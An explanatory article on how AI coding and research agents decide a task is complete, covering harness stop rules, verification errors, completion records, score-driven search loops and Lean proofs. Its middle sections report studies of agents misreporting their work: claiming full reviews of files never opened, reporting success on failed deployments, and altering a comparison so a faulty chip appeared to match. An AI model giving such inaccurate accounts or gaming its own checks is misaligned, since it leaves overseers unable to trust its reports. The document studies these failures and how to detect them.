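# How Autonomous AI Agents Decide a Task Is Complete: Single Scores, Reviews and Approval Gates

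## What it means for an agent's task to be complete

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, reads what they return and picks its next action, until the loop ends. Software called the harness runs the loop, supplies the tools and determines whether another turn starts. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot all work this way, mostly on programming. People now leave agents to work for hours without supervision, so an agent needs some rule for when its task is done. The rules in use range from accepting the agent's statement that it has finished to requiring a person to approve the result.

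### The agent loop and where it ends

By the definition in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), loops are "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met", which leaves open what the condition is. In most products the default condition is very simple. The loop has five steps in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a page for developers who build on Claude Code:

1. The model receives the task, together with its instructions, the tool definitions and any earlier conversation.
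2. The model responds with text, with requests for tool calls, or with both.
3. The harness runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.
5. The model produces a response without a tool call. The loop ends, and the harness returns that last text as the result.

An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite and see three failures, read two files, edit one, run the suite again and then write that all the tests pass. The only thing that marks this last message as the end is that it contains no tool call. GitHub documents the same rule for Copilot, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex. Bolin adds that the closing message may be a question to the user, which also ends the loop. When the loop ends, Bolin writes, "From the agent's perspective, its work is complete".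 In Bolin's example, the agent reports that it has added an architecture diagram, and the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed.

The decision to stop is thus a by-product of what the model writes next. Anthropic's harness then attaches a status to the result. Separate statuses record that a run crashed or hit a developer's cap on turns or spending. The status `success` means that "Claude finished the task normally", so the model stopped on its own. By default, the harness assigns this status without testing anything.

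Other harnesses wait for an explicit signal, such as a call to a tool named "done", but the model still sends that signal. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) lists thirteen agent frameworks in which the model's own output helps determine whether the agent continues or stops. Harnesses can also apply their own stopping rules, but a developer has to write those for each task. The paper includes a run from a telecom support benchmark where the task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps. The agent measured 27.5 Mbps but still called the "done" tool, and the harness ended the run.

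### Four meanings of "done"

That run was complete in one sense but not in another. An example from OpenAI's guide to Goals, a Codex feature that keeps an agent working toward a stated outcome, helps show the difference. The task is to bring a checkout page's 95th-percentile response time (p95) below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests keep passing. This is the time within which 95 of every 100 requests finish. Suppose it starts at 180 ms.

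In the weakest sense, a task is complete when the agent says it is. This statement, whether in words or in a status field, is a completion claim. The agent may base it on a careful measurement or on nothing at all. For example, an agent that has reduced p95 latency to 135 ms can still write that the checkout is now fast, although OpenAI counts the task as unfinished at that latency. A completion claim is a false success if an independent check shows that the task is unfinished.

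In a stronger sense, a task is complete when a check passes. Here, that means the benchmark reports 118 ms and the correctness tests pass. OpenAI also counts a page that runs under 120 ms but fails its tests as not done. If the benchmark cannot run, the agent should report that obstacle instead of declaring success. But a check covers only the cases it tests. Suppose the benchmark always buys the same item, and the agent speeds it up by storing the answer for that item. The benchmark time falls to 118 ms, but customers with other items in their carts wait as long as before.

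"Done" can mean that the world is in the state the task requires, which is what those customers experience. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the checkout page, the outcome is the response time on real orders, which nobody can observe until the change is live.

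Finally, the person who asked may or may not accept the result. An engineer could reasonably turn down a change that reaches 110 ms on real traffic by adding a second database for the team to maintain. The request didn't rule out a second database, because people rarely write down everything they care about. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real software issues and grades their fixes with tests. METR found that the projects' maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may well differ for current models. METR also notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

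A task can be complete in a later one of these four senses without being complete in the earlier ones. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Whether that result is acceptable depends on who is judging it, since the airline might have seen the loophole differently from the passenger.

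### Stopping too early and stopping too late

An agent can stop work too early or too late. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes both errors in a list of ten kinds of agent failure. It calls stopping before the task is fully complete "premature termination" and continuing after completion "termination miss". On the checkout task, an agent that stops at 135 ms has stopped too early. One that keeps tuning after reaching 118 ms with the tests passing wastes money and may break one of those tests.

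Agents often stop early on long tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 65.6% of the runs, the agent ended the work itself, at a median of 32% of the budget, and it claimed completion in 86.7% of those cases. Other runs of the same model on the same task that were within five points of the stopped run and still working gained a further 4.8 points out of 100, on average, by the deadline. AutoLab grades work on a scale, so an agent that stops early there misses out on improvement but may still have met every stated requirement. The results do show that a completion claim is poor evidence that no useful work remains.

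Late stopping is partly a problem of software design. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can keep triggering model or tool calls without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. One project kept calling the model as long as the model's output included web search requests, and added every request to the message history, so each call cost more than the last. The loop's exit depended on the model's output, which Hou and colleagues do not count as a firm bound. Besides the cost, such a loop can repeat actions with outside effects, such as creating a ticket. The count covers only faults visible in source code, so it leaves out agents that repeat steps without progress for reasons no code analysis could find. Anthropic also warns that even a sound loop can run long on an open-ended request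 like "improve this codebase" if it has no limits.

Finishing a task and recognising that it is finished also appear to be separate abilities. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, put 20 models in simulated houses, where each model saw only camera images and had to end every episode with a report on the state of its task. They scored the state of the house and the report separately, which gives four outcomes:

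- the agent never completes the task;
- it completes the task but drifts on without closing, like an agent that turns on a lamp and then continues to walk around the house;
- it reports a success that the state of the house does not support;
- it completes the task and reports this correctly.

Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, brought the house into the required state in almost the same share of episodes, 40.4% and 39.9%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 also ended with a correct report in 37.1% of episodes, but InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps before reporting anything. The agents got no signal that an action had worked. Coding agents usually do, so the gap between reaching the required state and correctly reporting it may be narrower for them.

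Even though its task is incomplete, an agent that cannot run the benchmark or has used up its budget should stop and say what is missing. OpenAI's guide treats both cases as endings distinct from completion. A harness that records either one as "done" creates a false success just by mislabeling the run.

### The two errors of a check

A check on finished work has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone. Liu (2026) notes in *When May an Agent Stop?* that a rule which always answers "continue" never accepts wrong work but is useless.

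In Liu's own experiment, a single check made both errors. Liu gave a language model the full records of synthetic tasks and asked it whether the agent could stop. The model accepted 56 of the 288 cases in which Liu had planted a fault (a false acceptance rate of 19%) and rejected 18 of the 36 sound cases (a false rejection rate of 50%). Liu chose the mix of faults, so these rates do not predict how the model would perform on everyday work.

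Nor do the two rates tell a user how far to trust an accepted result, because that also depends on how good the work was to begin with. Write p for the share of work that is correct, a for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

a(1 − p) / (a(1 − p) + (1 − r)p).

A check that protects users of a strong agent fairly well may give users of a weak agent little protection. For example, a check with a = 20% and r = 10% accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 60 of 100 attempts are correct, it accepts 54 correct attempts and 8 wrong ones, so about 13% of what it accepts is wrong. If only 20 are correct, it accepts 18 correct attempts and 16 wrong ones, so about 47% of what it accepts is wrong.

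False rejection gets less attention, but ordinary tests regularly produce it. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI observes that a software project's tests can be too strict because they were written to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. Anthropic reports a similar fault in the benchmark Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at one specific path, a correct script can fail.

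When a check controls whether an agent may stop, a false acceptance ends the run before the task is complete. A false rejection keeps the agent working on a finished task, and it may use up its remaining budget or damage a good result while trying to satisfy a faulty check.

### Who decides, on what evidence, and with what power

Three questions bring out most of the differences between methods of deciding completion: who decides, what evidence they see, and whether they can block.

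The agent that did the work, a program, another model or a person may decide whether a task is complete. Liu separates proposing completion from authorising it, so the agent does not approve its own work. The agent may propose that it is finished, and a program with fixed rules then permits or refuses the stop.

A decider may see only the agent's closing message, or it may also see the run record, which stores the sequence of messages, tool calls, results and file changes. It may also inspect the resulting state and run new tests on it. On the checkout task, a reviewer who reads only the changed code can spot a missing validation step but cannot check the 118 ms measurement. Rerunning the benchmark can check that measurement but does not show how the code performs under real traffic. Even a rigorous check of the run record is limited to what the record contains. Liu says the method in *When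 May an Agent Stop?* shows, under declared assumptions, that the recorded run supports a claim, not that the claim is true of the outside world.

Whether a check can stop an agent from finishing depends on the harness. An agent may run the correctness suite, see a failure and stop anyway. If the harness runs the same suite and starts another turn whenever a test fails, the agent cannot finish until every test passes. When the check runs also matters. Commitment is the step after which a result takes effect outside the agent's workspace, such as a merge, a payment or a sent message. A fault found before commitment means another round of work, but if it is found afterwards, the business may already have lost a customer.

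### Completion as a record

With so many things that "done" can mean, a single yes or no loses most of the information. Dotta (2026), in *What Does Done Even Mean?*, proposes to treat completion as an object with several fields. Dotta created Paperclip, a system that coordinates the work of many agents, and offers this as practical advice, without measurements of its effect. For the checkout task, just after the agent stops, the record might look like this:

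| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Code change to the checkout service |
| Scope | Ready for merge review, not for deployment |
| Standard | p95 below 120 ms on the checkout benchmark; all correctness tests pass |
| Evidence | Benchmark output of 118 ms and a test log, both from the agent's own run |
| Verifier | A second agent; pending |
| Sign-off | The service's maintainer; pending |
| Remaining risk | No measurement on real traffic |
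| Next action | The second agent reruns the benchmark and the tests |

The record keeps the agent's claim without treating it as an approval, and it names each stronger form of assurance. Dotta distinguishes a claim by the producer, a review that finds no obvious problems, verification against a standard, approval by someone authorized to give it, accountability for the decision, and survival in real use.

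Someone has to set the standard before the work starts, or the agent can fit it to whatever it has produced. For Codex, OpenAI advises stating the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, the constraints that must hold, the files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report. Liu's method goes further by making the record verifiable by a program. Every required answer must cite the tool results behind it, and the program recomputes the answer from those results. Neither approach helps with a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the standard for the checkout page omits the load on the database, every field in the record can be correct while the database is close to failing.

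### The methods in use

Developers currently decide completion in six main ways, often with several in the same system:

- **The agent's own report.** The agent that did the work judges it from what it has seen, and the harness ends the run on its completion claim.
- **A single score.** A program reduces the work to one number, such as a test pass rate or a response time, and accepts or rejects the work on that number.
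- **Post-run analysis.** After the agent has stopped, a person or a program examines the run record or the resulting state to judge what the agent did.
- **Reviewer rounds.** A model or person other than the producing agent examines the work and reports faults, and the agent revises it, once or several times over.
- **Gates.** The harness enforces a check, so that the agent cannot finish or move to the next stage until the work passes.
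- **Approval gates.** The harness holds the result back from commitment until an authorised person or process has recorded a decision to let it through.

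## Completion decided by the agent's own report

The simplest way to decide that a task is complete is to accept the agent's report that it is, as most products do by default. This requires nothing extra, and it is the baseline for every other method, since a test suite or a reviewer is worth adding only if it catches errors missing from the agent's report.

Several 2026 studies compared agents' reports with run records or hidden tests. They found that agents rarely report failure when the work succeeded but often claim success when it failed, though how often they do this varies a lot between models and tasks.

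### Claims about work the agent did not do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents accurately report how much of a job they did. It has five file-review tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each task involves 100 to 519 files, and the agent must write a one-page brief and say how it scoped its review. Nothing prevents the agent from finishing, since all the files are present and together they fit in the context window of each proprietary model.

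Smyth and colleagues used the run record to determine which files each agent had opened. They applied a lenient test, counting a file as opened if a single line unique to it appeared anywhere in the tool results. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of opened and unopened files. The researchers tested twelve models with 20 runs per task, totaling 1,140 runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks).

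In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. Skipping files may be sensible if the agent says so, but it said so in only 152 of these 774 incomplete runs. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 and didn't mention the unread files in 213. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

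In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports are misleading even though they contain no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line in one run and named the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

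Each task also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm that someone had switched off. This shows what the unread files cost:

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

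Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The unread files seem to be the cause, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. But readers of such an admission know to look further, unlike readers of a false claim of full coverage.

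These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thoroughness, and found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. However, their measure can overstate how much agents read. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

### What subagents changed

Many harnesses let an agent hand parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and report back. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave six Claude and GPT models the same five tasks. They required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195.

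However, 93.8% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, compared with 80.7% without subagents. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, while reports that admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12. So a user who requires subagents will receive fewer misleading reports, but will also get less warning when a review is incomplete. One plausible reason is that the main agent sees only what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

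### Real checks of the wrong thing

Agents also report false successes after testing their work. DeployBench, a benchmark by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), asks an agent to get the software behind a published research paper running on a fresh machine. Its 51 tasks range from machine learning to custom operating-system kernels. When the agent finishes, it must write a file giving the setup's status as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. A hidden test then runs a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments.

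Five models made one attempt at each task, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. The agent itself ended 102 of the failed runs, and the rest ran out of time or steps. The agent reported SUCCESS in 60 of those 102 runs and PARTIAL in 32.

In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent checked its work before stopping by running a real script, program or training command from the paper's software. In the other 16, it ran only a superficial check, such as confirming that a package would load. Wang and colleagues call a real check "self-validation drift" if it tests the wrong target, is weaker than the required one, or misses some of the task's requirements.

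One example is AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks with little compute. An agent running GPT-5.3-Codex installed the software and wrote a small test that applied the method's core component to a toy model. The test passed, and the agent reported SUCCESS. The AdaLoRA paper's experiment adapts a real language model, which requires additional software packages. The agent's test never used those packages, so it did not reveal that one was missing, and the hidden test crashed as a result.

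The instructions may have encouraged this. They called for "a simple smoke test", a quick check that the software runs at all, and told the agent not to run the full experiments. An agent that followed them literally could miss what the hidden test required. But the instructions also told the agent to work out from the paper what a minimal test should be, and a toy model was a poor choice.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a more recent model, Kimi K3, on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. It reviews all 45 tasks that the model failed, out of 63 attempted, in a harness called openJiuwen. In 35 of the 45, the agent finished with a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified every specified requirement. Within this set, a claim of full verification did not distinguish failed tasks from successful ones. The review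 covers one model in one harness with one counted run per task, so it is weak evidence of how often other agents do this.

One of the tasks was to design a chip for an 8-bit game console whose video output had to match a reference picture pixel by pixel. The agent did not have the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console to compare against. Real repairs then cut the number of mismatched pixels more than a hundredfold. To eliminate the rest, the agent changed the comparison so that frame 60 from its model was set against frame 40 from the chip. The mismatch fell to zero, which the agent took as proof of a perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. The same AI model in a different harness found and removed the remaining defect, and passed.

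openJiuwen also prompts the agent to re-check every requirement before it finishes. On the console task, the agent responded with seven more turns of checking, all using the same faulty comparison, and again reported a perfect match. The prompt appeared on 54 of the 63 tasks, and Li and colleagues found no case, among the pairs of runs they compared closely, in which it decided the outcome. Asking an agent to check again seems to help little if it goes back to the same evidence.

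### Reports of success and reports of failure

Agents are much better at recognising success than failure. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CodeActionBench*, a set of 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or hanging up a mug, in which an agent writes code to control a simulated two-armed robot. The agent ends an attempt by calling a "done" tool and stating whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the outcome, but the agent never sees the result.

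The three strongest combinations of model and harness correctly reported success in 88% to 98% of their successful attempts. They correctly reported failure in only 70% (GPT-6 Astra in Codex), 37% (Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness) and 29% (Opus 5 in Claude Code) of their failed attempts. Part of this gap comes from attempts that ran out of budget before the agent reported anything. Across all nine combinations, 345 of 491 failed attempts ended without a claim. When agents did make a claim, they were wrong about 74 of 146 failed attempts and two of 175 successful ones.

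The high rate on successful attempts is weak evidence of good judgment, because an agent that always claimed success would score 100% there. The failed attempts are a better test, and the agents reported only about half of those correctly. GPT-6 Astra did considerably better, with 14 correct reports of failure and three false reports of success, so newer models may be better at this.

A user can rely more on an agent's report that it failed or only partly finished a task than on its report of success. In the robot tasks, 72 of 74 reports of failure were correct, compared with 173 of 247 reports of success. In DeployBench, 32 of the 33 runs that an agent ended with a PARTIAL report failed the hidden test. Of the runs that ended with a SUCCESS report, at most 58 passed and 60 failed, so those reports were correct at most about half of the time.

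The reliability of a success report also depends on how often the agent succeeds. In DeployBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 25 runs itself. Five of these failed, and it reported SUCCESS in all five. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 45 runs, of which 42 failed, and it reported SUCCESS in 17 of those. Although GPT-5.4-Mini reported SUCCESS in a smaller share of its failed runs, at most 3 in 20 of its SUCCESS reports were correct. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figure may have been as high as 20 in 25, because most of the runs it ended were successful.

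### Reports in everyday work

The benchmarks above test unsupervised agents on difficult tasks. For ordinary use, the best evidence comes from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from such conversations and compared each with the record of the preceding work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

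Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, a user reported that a server was failing because of missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code discarded every database command, because each one began with a comment. Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

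Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found a much lower rate, with severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues count a report if any claim in it goes beyond the evidence, even when the task itself is complete, while Transluce counts only severe cases. The rate at which agents falsely claim to have finished an entire everyday task probably lies between the two.

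### Why the reports are wrong

Some false reports come from unfinished checking, most clearly in OverclaimBench, where agents skipped files. Agents can also miss errors in material they have read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step correctly, as though the model had recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one on the page. A reviewer that does this can honestly report that it found no errors.

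A wrong acceptance criterion explains more of the failures in DeployBench and Terminal-Bench 4. None of these agents could see the test that would grade them, so each had to write its own. An agent that misunderstands a task is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding. As the console chip example shows, more effort does not fix this, but a better criterion might. Li and colleagues recommend giving the agent checkable requirements where the task allows it.

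Neither explanation accounts for an agent that opens one file and claims to have read 240. Smyth and colleagues suggest that such cases come from a pressure to wrap up, created by training. If the graders used in training cannot tell finished work from a convincing account of it, admitting a gap may earn a model less reward than claiming completeness. Finishing also takes more work as a task gets longer, but claiming to have finished does not. It is also possible that on easy training tasks, models always did the work they reported, so training never taught them to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it.

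Smyth and colleagues did not test this account, and the evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs were misleading. Task difficulty can't fully explain the errors either, since *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found more false successes on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after minimal exploration. Anthropic has also found that agents judge their own work leniently, which would make all of these errors worse.

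### Whether models know that their reports are false

A run record can show that a claim is false, but not that the model meant to mislead. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting and correcting false reports, therefore uses the term "Agent Completion Unfaithfulness" instead of "deception". Smyth and colleagues also define overclaiming without reference to intent.

Even so, the records differ in how much evidence the agent had that its report was false. The AdaLoRA agent had none, since it had seen only a passing test. In OverclaimBench, the contradicting evidence was in the agent's own record of tool calls. In three of the Terminal-Bench 4 failures, the agent noticed a discrepancy during its checks and explained it away, for instance as a bug in its own test. Each time, the grader failed the work on that point. These agents dismissed a warning, but a person who does the same may sincerely believe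 the excuse. An agent's admission when challenged is also weak evidence that it already knew of the error, because it may have discovered the error only when it looked again, as happened with the database tables.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a model's internal activations. The researchers gave agents running Qwen3-14B, a small open model, tasks with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file. Some runs ended with an honest report of the problem, and others with a guess or a fabricated result. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish the two groups using activations recorded before the first step that revealed which way a run would go. Given one run of each kind, the detector ranked the deceptive one as more suspicious about 89% of the time. It did no worse without the last seven steps before the decision,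 but early in a run it performed close to chance.

The researchers also shifted activations towards the honest pattern in runs that the detector had flagged, and 56% of the selected deceptive runs then ended honestly. This suggests that the internal pattern influences what the agent does, but the pattern may not represent knowledge that a report is false. Every run faced an obstacle, so the detector must be picking up more than the obstacle itself. However, it could be detecting a tendency to improvise when a tool fails, which the model may not recognise as dishonest. The experiment also did not test the more common case in which nothing blocks the task and the agent stops early.

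## Completion decided by one score

An agent that tests its own work can choose a test that is too weak, as many of the DeployBench agents did. A score fixed in advance removes that choice. This works very well when the check is exact, as with a computer-checked proof. But most scores depend partly on luck, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps whatever scores best will also keep some that scored well by chance.

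### The autoresearch loop

The best-known example is autoresearch, an open-source project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Its agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. As *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes it, the agent proposes a change, tests it, and keeps it only if the score improves.

The project keeps the work and its measurement in separate files. According to a guide by the software vendor Verdent, a person writes the instructions in one file, and these allow the agent to edit only a second file, which holds the training code. A third file handles the data and the evaluation, and the agent must never change it. After a first run of the unmodified code sets the score to beat, each cycle has five steps:

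1. The agent edits the training code and saves the change as a commit.
2. The code trains a model for exactly five minutes.
3. The frozen evaluation measures the model on validation text, which the model did not train on.
4. If the score is better than the best so far, the commit stays. If it is equal or worse, the agent reverts to the previous version.
5. The agent records the result in a log and starts again.

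The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of the validation text, so lower is better. The website Garry's List explains that counting per byte allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies. The time limit stops the agent from improving the score by training for longer, and it allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

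adlrocha's blog post *Auto-research* describes a 10.5-hour session on one H100 chip that improved the score by about 2.8%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. The score favors whatever trains best in five minutes on that chip, so the results may not carry over to other machines or longer training.

Even autoresearch does not rely on the score alone. Under its instructions, a tiny gain isn't worth keeping if it makes the code much more complicated, which leaves some decisions to the agent. The ban on changing the evaluation is also an instruction, so anyone who doubts the agent will comply can enforce it with file permissions.

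Fortune (2026) reports the objection that Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of automated search methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. The rule for keeping a change is indeed old, and it has the same statistical problems when an agent applies it.

### Accepting a change and ending the search

The score in autoresearch determines whether a change is kept, but not when the work is complete. The agent's instructions, as quoted by VibeCodeHQ, include "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue". Fortune mentions a stopping criterion among the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with this passage. A search that should end without a person's help needs a second rule for when to stop, and there are three common ones.

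A threshold ends the search once the score reaches a target, such as 120 milliseconds for the checkout page. This suits tasks where the user knows what score is good enough, but one lucky measurement can end the search too soon. A budget ends it after a set number of runs, hours or dollars, whether or not the result is good. A plateau rule ends it when further changes stop improving the score. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a system that builds specialised models and uses a plateau rule, stopping when it detects convergence. The paper also warns that using the same test cases to find errors, choose between models and decide when to stop can fit the chosen model to those cases.

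Stopping at a plateau is reasonable because gains can become rarer and smaller as a search continues. *Rehearse* (2026) analysed logs from AutoSOTA, another system in which agents optimise a metric. The share of proposed changes that improved the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth iteration on, and the average gain from those improvements fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Late in a search, real gains may therefore be smaller than the random variation in the score, and a loop that continues will accept a growing share of changes by luck.

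*Regimes* (2026) documents a loop that continued after its gains had stopped. The loop was improving a system on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory, and accepted any change with a gain above zero on held-out questions. It accepted one change with a gain of 0.01, which corrected seven answers and made six others wrong. It accepted five changes in a row, the last two of which were no better than chance. The total gain reached 0.09 after the best of the five but had fallen to 0.01 by the end. The loop stopped only when it ran out of error types to work on. *Regimes* proposes a plateau rule as the fix but does not test it.

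A plateau is harder to recognise when no score measures the value of the work. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that turns a hypothesis into a draft research paper. Early versions often kept revising long after the main results were sound, which wasted money and occasionally made the paper worse. The system now limits the number of iterations and prompts a person for direction when it estimates that further gains will be small.

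### When one criterion is enough

A single check can decide completion by itself if it always gives the same verdict on the same work, uses few enough resources to run on every attempt, and is hard to pass with work that lacks the property the user wants. Such work might otherwise pass because, for instance, the agent memorised the answers or an average hides the failures.

A loop like autoresearch can run without meeting all of these requirements. Abdelmoneum and colleagues attribute many recent successes of agents to a bounded domain, short evaluation loops and an automatic objective. Autoresearch has all three, but its score still varies by chance.

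Machine-checked proofs come closest to meeting the stricter requirements. In the programming language Lean, an author writes both a mathematical statement and its proof. The software checks that every step follows from fixed rules, and the code fails to compile if one doesn't, so an invalid proof can't pass by luck, however many an agent submits.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts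 did.

This is weak statistical evidence for Lean. The three withdrawals had a single cause, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so an error in a random manuscript would probably have been in one of those anyway. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean rejects a proof when a line has the wrong sign, because that line does not follow from the one before it.

A proof checker checks a proof only against the statement it is given. One example from Xena is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but the attempt allows any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, but it still compiles. Lean would at least reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof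 can be valid without establishing what the paper claims.

The code can also prove less than the main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promises formal versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. But a program that counted a paper as complete when its Lean code compiled would have marked those papers as fully verified.

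Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted four days after the release that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results. In November, Xena wrote that many of the papers still awaited such checks, though it saw no reason to expect failures. An expert can usually read a formal statement quickly, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. Another company's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

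Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. Xena reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and that the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let an invalid proof through, so its false acceptance rate is very low but not zero. Most of the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem.

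### How a search accumulates luck

Few tasks have a check that gives the same result every time. A model's validation score depends partly on the random numbers used in training, and response times vary between measurements. In autoresearch, Karpathy found that a gain from a 5% warmup, a gradual start to training, did not reproduce in a later session. Setting the random seed to 137 didn't help in that session either. A seed only selects which random numbers the program uses, so any gain from changing it is likely to be luck.

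A search can raise its best score by luck alone. Suppose an agent tries 50 changes, none of which has any real effect. The loop scores each change once and keeps it if it beats the best score so far. Including the starting version's, there are 51 scores, and they differ only by chance.

The loop keeps change number k if its score is the best of the first k + 1. Each of those scores is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 1/(k + 1). The expected number of changes kept is therefore

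1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/51 ≈ 3.5.

That is a false acceptance rate of only 7%, but the loop rejects every useless change only if the starting version has the best of all 51 scores, which has about a 2% chance of happening. In most runs, the log will list a few improvements even though the system has not improved. About two of the 3.5 acceptances come from the first ten changes, so the log will also look like that of a normal search, with quick early progress followed by a plateau.

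The best score also overstates the quality of the work. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 51 scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, the agent would report a gain of about 2.25 points when the real gain is zero.

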